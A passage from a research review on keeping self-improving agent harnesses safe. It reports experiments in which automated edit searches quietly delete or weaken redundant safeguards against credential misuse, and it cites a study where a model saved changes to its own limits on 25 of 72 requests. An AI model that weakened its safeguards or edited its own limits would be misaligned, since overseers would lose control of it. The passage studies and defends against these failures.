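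On a benchmark of data science problems, the rule accepted 2 of 288 edits. On separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the edits appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent generated them. These estimates are rough, but further runs gave evidence that at least one rejected edit was a real improvement. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a stalled search lacks good edits or only the evidence to accept them.

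In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) finds that this problem gets worse as a search gets longer if safe and unsafe candidates have overlapping test results. Suppose the two groups' average results are one standard deviation apart, and the designer allows one false pass per million unsafe candidates. The best possible filter would then pass only about 87 of every million safe candidates.

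The same formula gives a less extreme result for a search with 80 candidates and a 5% budget split equally among them. The gate would pass about 1.3% of safe candidates if the averages were one standard deviation apart, and 41% if they were three apart. If the overlap comes only from measurement noise, making the test nine times as long would increase the separation from one standard deviation to three. Improving the test therefore helps the search more than increasing the budget does.

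Scrivens's theorem concerns changes to continuous parameters, so it may not apply directly to edits of code. It also assumes that the test doesn't get better at separating the two groups. Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for gates with a fixed error budget and bounded evidence per test, and note that it may not apply if the evidence grows. A gate that requires a valid proof is not subject to either limit because it makes no false passes.

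### Errors that a budget can't control

An error budget controls chance errors in measuring a score, but a gate can fail even when it measures perfectly. Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Their proof relies on candidates whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision. A gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals can't always succeed either. The same is true of a gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time, because a computer could work through all the possible choices and turn it into a gate that makes none. Hiding the gate's code makes the problematic candidate harder to write, but that candidate still exists.

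The guarantee holds again if the gate evaluates only what a candidate does within a fixed time and considers a finite number of candidates, because it can then run them all and choose one with a higher score. A candidate that ran the whole gate internally to compute the gate's decision would exceed the time limit, so the construction behind the proof no longer works. Searches with timeouts and a fixed number of candidates can meet these conditions, but the guarantee covers only the time-limited score.

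Many correct decisions about that score can still make the agent worse. In Moser and colleagues' example, a slow agent loses half its ability while its time-limited score rises. SGM could correctly certify every step as an improvement in the declared score. Since none of the tests in the example is wrong, a smaller δ wouldn't help.

The impossibility result is a weak objection to practical filters because it concerns the worst case over all possible programs. It doesn't rule out a useful filter for a restricted kind of edit, and it doesn't apply to filters that consult a person. The decline in true score is more worrying because it can happen with ordinary candidates. Nobody knows how large it could become between occasional longer tests if the editor adapts to the test schedule.

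A weighted objective doesn't avoid these problems. A program that accepts any increase in the weighted sum is also an automated gate, so it faces the same limits. Chance errors also remain, in the form of inflated scores. If 80 candidates are equally safe and each safety score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average. A weighted objective rewards that whole error, while a filter rewards only the part a candidate needs to pass, as with points gained by gaming.

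A weighted objective also has no false passes, because it never classifies a candidate as unsafe. To apply an error budget like SGM's to safety, the designer would have to add a threshold for what counts as safe enough.

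## How safeguards disappear while every candidate passes

A search can remove an agent's safeguards even if the gate measures every candidate's behaviour correctly. Suppose an assistant's notes contain login details for several people. Each note names its owner, and a rule lets the assistant use a stored password only if it matches the user's own. If either safeguard alone would stop the assistant from logging in as the wrong person, deleting one has no effect that a safety test can measure, so only task success determines whether the deletion passes the gate.

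*Masked Erosion* (Hau-Sing So, Daixian Liu and Weicai Long, October 2026) calls such a deletion masked because the remaining safeguard hides its effect. The deletion does no harm at the time, but it matters later if the search also deletes the remaining safeguard, or if someone runs the harness with a model that doesn't follow that safeguard reliably.

### Margin

The paper defines a harness's margin as the smallest number of further deletions that would make it unsafe, meaning that the agent causes harm in more than 5% of test runs. Its main example has four safeguards:

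- owner labels on the notes;
- a credential check, which compares a stored login with the user's own;
- an account check, which confirms after login that the account belongs to the user;
- a general rule against using other people's accounts.

The researchers measured the harm rate for all 16 combinations, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model. The table shows seven of them.

| Safeguards left | Harm (%) | Margin |
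| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0 | 2 |
| Owner labels, credential check, general rule | 0 | 2 |
| Credential check, general rule | 2.5 | 1 |
| Credential check | 0.8 | 1 |
| Account check, general rule | 5.8 | 0 |
| General rule | 16.7 | 0 |
| None | 69.2 | 0 |

The full harness has a margin of 2. No single deletion makes it unsafe, but deleting both the owner labels and the credential check results in a harm rate of 5.8%.

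The first four rows follow one of the searches. Its gate rejected any candidate that caused new harm in the current batch of tasks, yet it accepted three deletions in a row. On a separate set of tasks, the final harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. The original harness caused no harm with either model.

Safeguards that are interchangeable for one model may not be for another. The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, relied mainly on the owner labels, which this search had deleted. Across the final harnesses from several searches, it misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the labels and at least one other safeguard remained, in 9 of 40 when only the labels remained, and in 89 of 200 without the labels.

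The 57.5% figure has limited practical significance because it comes from Qwen3-30B, which solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks and is unlikely to be chosen for this job. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the same harness misused credentials in at most 5% of runs. The experiment shows what can happen if an operator changes the model without retesting the harness, but it doesn't measure how often operators do that.

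### Searches with planted deletions

The researchers ran 411 searches under ten gate rules in two environments. AppWorld simulates apps such as email and shopping, and the harm is misuse of credentials. OpsSim simulates a service in which the agent clears out stale entries and must not delete any still in use. OpsSim has four safeguards, including asking an entry's owner before deleting it.

In 393 of the searches, the researchers supplied the edits themselves. In each generation, they proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard and recorded whether the gate accepted the deletion. Most searches lasted eight generations and compared each candidate with its parent on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

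The table compares five of the rules in AppWorld, with six searches for each.

| The gate accepts a candidate if it | Searches that reached an unsafe harness | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B (%) | Tasks solved with DeepSeek (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| solves more tasks than its parent | 5 | 0.33 | 48 | 36 |
| also causes no new harm in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40 | 41 |
| solves more tasks and passes a 120-run harm audit | 0 | 1.17 | 21 | 44 |
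| solves more tasks and stays safe without any one safeguard | 0 | 1.33 | 4 | 37 |
| solves significantly more tasks | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4 | 39 |

In the 120-run audit, every harness stayed safe with DeepSeek, but five of the six final harnesses were one deletion away from being unsafe. A masked deletion added harm in only about 1.6% of runs, so a batch with four traps would reveal it about 6% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% would take about 700 runs per harness.

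A control experiment confirmed that the overlap causes the problem. In a version of OpsSim where only one safeguard blocked each kind of trap, the 120-run audit rejected all 23 deletions that had raised the measured task score, and every harness kept all its safeguards.

### Random loss

The significance test did best in AppWorld, although it didn't use the harm results. Deleting a safeguard there had little effect on task success, so most of the deletions that passed the simplest gate did so by luck. That gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, and it would have accepted an edit with no effect more than a third of the time. The apparent gains didn't carry over to new tasks, where the final harnesses from the simplest gate solved 36%, compared with 40% for the original.

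The paper calls this drift, after the term in population genetics for changes that spread by chance. Requiring a statistically significant gain reduced the acceptance rate to 4%, but the test was almost as strict with real improvements. It would have accepted an edit that truly raised task success by 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the simplest gate. The test also only slows the loss of safeguards. Even with it, the researchers project a 19% chance of an unsafe harness by generation 64 and a 77% chance by generation 200.

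### When deleting a safeguard really helps

Significance tests don't protect safeguards that make the agent worse at its task. With a limit of three steps per task in OpsSim, an agent with all four safeguards solved 30% of the ordinary tasks, and an agent with none solved all of them. Deleting a safeguard can therefore bring a real gain, which a good test of task success will detect. The paper calls this selection, to distinguish it from drift.

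The difference depends on

z = gain × √n / σ

where n is the number of tasks in the batch and σ is the standard deviation, from task to task, of the difference between candidate and parent. The simplest gate accepts a deletion with a probability of about Φ(z), and a significance test at the 5% level with a probability of about Φ(z − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gain is zero, a larger batch doesn't help the deletion pass. If the gain is real, z grows with the size of the batch. Across all the recorded decisions with planted deletions, the significance test accepted 9 of the 292 deletions with z below 1.645 and 46 of the 92 with a higher z.

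The researchers wanted to control how much one safeguard lowered the agent's task performance. They first gave the agent a fourth step, which let it use the safeguards without doing worse on the task. Then they had some owners never reply to its questions, so an agent that had to ask those owners couldn't finish the task. The table shows how many of six searches ended with an unsafe harness under the significance test.

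| Tasks lost to the safeguard | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | – | 0 | 5 |
| 8% | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15% | 0 | 6 | – |

When the safeguard caused 15% of tasks to fail, doubling the batch from 20 to 40 tasks reduced the number of safe harnesses from six to none. Counting the tasks gives a rough explanation. A candidate that solves every task its parent solves passes the test if it also solves at least five that the parent fails, because the chance of five wins in a row by luck is 1 in 32. If deleting the safeguard lets the candidate solve an extra 15% of tasks, a batch of 20 contains three such tasks on average, and at least five about 17% of the time. A batch of 40 contains six on average, and at least five about 74% of the time.

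The results for 120 tasks are weaker because the researchers had only 60 distinct tasks of each kind, so each batch contained repeats. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances.

This gate measured only task success. With DeepSeek, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was sufficient on its own, so a large harm audit could have detected its deletion. But if a safeguard lowers performance and another still prevents the harm, an audit can't detect the loss of the first, however accurately the gate measures the performance gain.

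### Why neither a filter nor a weight helps

Under a weighted objective, the change in fitness from parent to candidate is

(1 − w) × change in task score + w × change in safety score

If a masked deletion leaves the safety score unchanged, any gain on the task raises the fitness for every safety weight w below 1. A filter gives the same result because parent and candidate both pass, so selection depends only on the task score. Keeping the objectives separate doesn't help either, since a candidate with a higher task score and the same safety score dominates its parent.

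A replay of recorded decisions with a harm penalty added tested this. In AppWorld, a gate that ignored harm accepted 57% of masked deletions and 42% of those that made the harness unsafe. With a penalty of 20 points of task success for each point of harm, the figures were 56% and 17%, the same as for a gate that vetoed any new harm in the batch. The penalty and the veto both blocked many of the deletions that did visible harm, but neither had much effect on the masked ones. The test did not include new searches, but the algebra makes a different outcome unlikely.

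### Without planted deletions

Planting a deletion in every generation shows what a gate lets through, but not how often an ordinary editor would propose one. In another 18 searches, a language model told to make the harness cheaper to run wrote its own edits. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often weakened one. For example, it rewrote the account check so that the agent performed it only if it already doubted who owned the login. When the account check was the only safeguard, harm occurred in 38% of runs with the original version and 63% with the rewritten one.

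These searches accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by 7.5 points on average, so at least some of the pressure to weaken safeguards came from real gains.

The researchers also ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times, scoring only task success. All three final harnesses kept the safety rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the notes as instructions to log in with the stored credentials. This did no harm with DeepSeek, but with Qwen3-30B the two harnesses misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original. The change didn't affect the margin, which counts only the safeguards on the researchers' list.

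*HarnessX* (2026) reports a similar pattern in task performance. Its gate rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Five edits of the same type passed in a row, and the sixth caused a 14% drop, although none of them violated the rule.

Losing a written safeguard sometimes makes no difference, because the model behaves well without it. When the researchers deleted the confirmation rule from a customer service benchmark, DeepSeek still asked the customer before each of the 136 changes it made. Losing safeguards is dangerous mainly for harms that the model doesn't avoid on its own.

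### Predictions that failed

The researchers registered 177 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 couldn't be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted. The other 7 didn't reverse any claim, but some complicate the findings. The researchers expected losses under the significance test to rise steadily with the cost of the safeguard, but all six searches lost protection at a cost of 15% and only four of six did at 32%. They also expected the veto on new harm to preserve every harness when safeguards didn't overlap, but it lost five of six because its small batches rarely contained the right kind of trap.

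The researchers first predicted selection in AppWorld and proposed drift after that prediction failed on a second sample. The batch-size result is stronger evidence, because they fixed their predictions before running those searches and every prediction held. Still, each environment has only one kind of harm and four written safeguards.

### Protecting the safety text

The simplest remedy is to make the safety text read-only. In four of the searches where a model wrote the edits, the researchers restored the parent's safety text before testing each candidate. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of tasks, more than under any other rule in those searches, and caused harm in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. The main drawback was wasted edits, since 16 candidates had changed only the safety text.

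Making text read-only can reduce task success more when safeguards take more work to follow. In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six harnesses safe, but they solved about 5 percentage points fewer tasks than harnesses from the simplest gate. Choosing that rule required knowing in advance which one mattered most. It's also hard to identify all the text that affects safety. One of the four harnesses in AppWorld kept every safety rule but gained a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

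Another remedy is to measure margin directly. The gate tests each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time and accepts it only if every such version stays safe. Suppose the search proposes deleting the owner labels from the full harness. If the credential check were also removed, the harm rate would be 5.8%, so the gate should reject the deletion. With exact harm rates, this rule would never let the margin fall from 2 to 1 when the search deletes whole safeguards. But the researchers estimated each rate from 30 runs, and four of the six final harnesses had a margin of 1.

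In AppWorld, this gate needed about as many extra runs as the 120-run audit and, with the weaker model, left the agent much safer. In OpsSim, it kept three of the four safeguards, but the agents' task success rate was 35 percentage points lower than under the simplest gate. The gate checks only whether a safeguard is present, not whether its wording has changed. In all three searches where a model wrote the edits, the gate let the model weaken the credential check.

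A judge model could screen edits for weaker wording instead. In a replay, one such judge would have blocked all seven accepted edits that relaxed a check. But on GEPA's edits, it mostly flagged stricter rules and missed the rewritten notes that led to harm.

### Protecting the check itself

These remedies also depend on keeping the gate where the agent can't edit it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that every way of doing this has weaknesses, even external approval and hardware limits. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) found that a model saved changes to its own limits on 25 of 72 ordinary requests when nothing prevented it. A check outside the model's editable settings blocked all 65 attempts in 167 tests.

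*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends that an edited harness never have broader access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had. Comparing a harness with its parent is safe here because the rule allows no increase in access, so small increases can't add up. But the rule would also block a useful edit that needs one more permission, unless someone outside the search approves it.

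Freezing everything that controls the search would reduce performance more. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues compared agents that could rewrite their own editing procedure with agents that had to keep the simple one they started with. The first group scored 0.710 at predicting whether conferences had accepted papers and 0.372 at designing rewards for a simulated robot, while the second scored 0 and 0.213. The zero exaggerates the difference because the starting agent didn't give its answers in the required format. A fixed procedure that people had adapted to each task scored 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly worse than the self-edited one.

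These experiments kept the evaluation fixed, so they show the value of improving how the agent writes edits, but not of letting it change the test. A designer can allow that improvement while preventing the agent from changing the test its edits must pass, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does with its evaluator.

### When the search can change its own rules

Some designers will want the tests to change too, because a fixed test misses new kinds of failure. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is riskier than an ordinary edit because an unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, while a weaker admission rule affects every later update. Tests written for the old editing procedure may also fail to cover the kinds of candidates that a new one produces. The paper is a survey and doesn't measure how often this happens. It recommends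 that approval of such changes stay with an authority that the changes can't alter. It also suggests scoring the same saved agents with the old and new evaluators, to distinguish a safer agent from a more lenient test.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for letting evaluators change. Its search improves coding agents together with the reviewers that grade them. Each reviewer stays fixed for a period, and a new one must do better on held-out examples with known answers to replace it. After a replacement, the search erases all scores that depended on the old reviewer. The search can't edit the scoring code or its own code.

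The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search with fixed evaluation. In a separate experiment on scientific papers, a reviewer from the search with fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted.

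These results concern work quality, not safety. A safety version would need held-out examples that include harnesses that still behave well despite missing or weakened safeguards. Otherwise, a new evaluator could replace the old one without detecting masked deletions any better.
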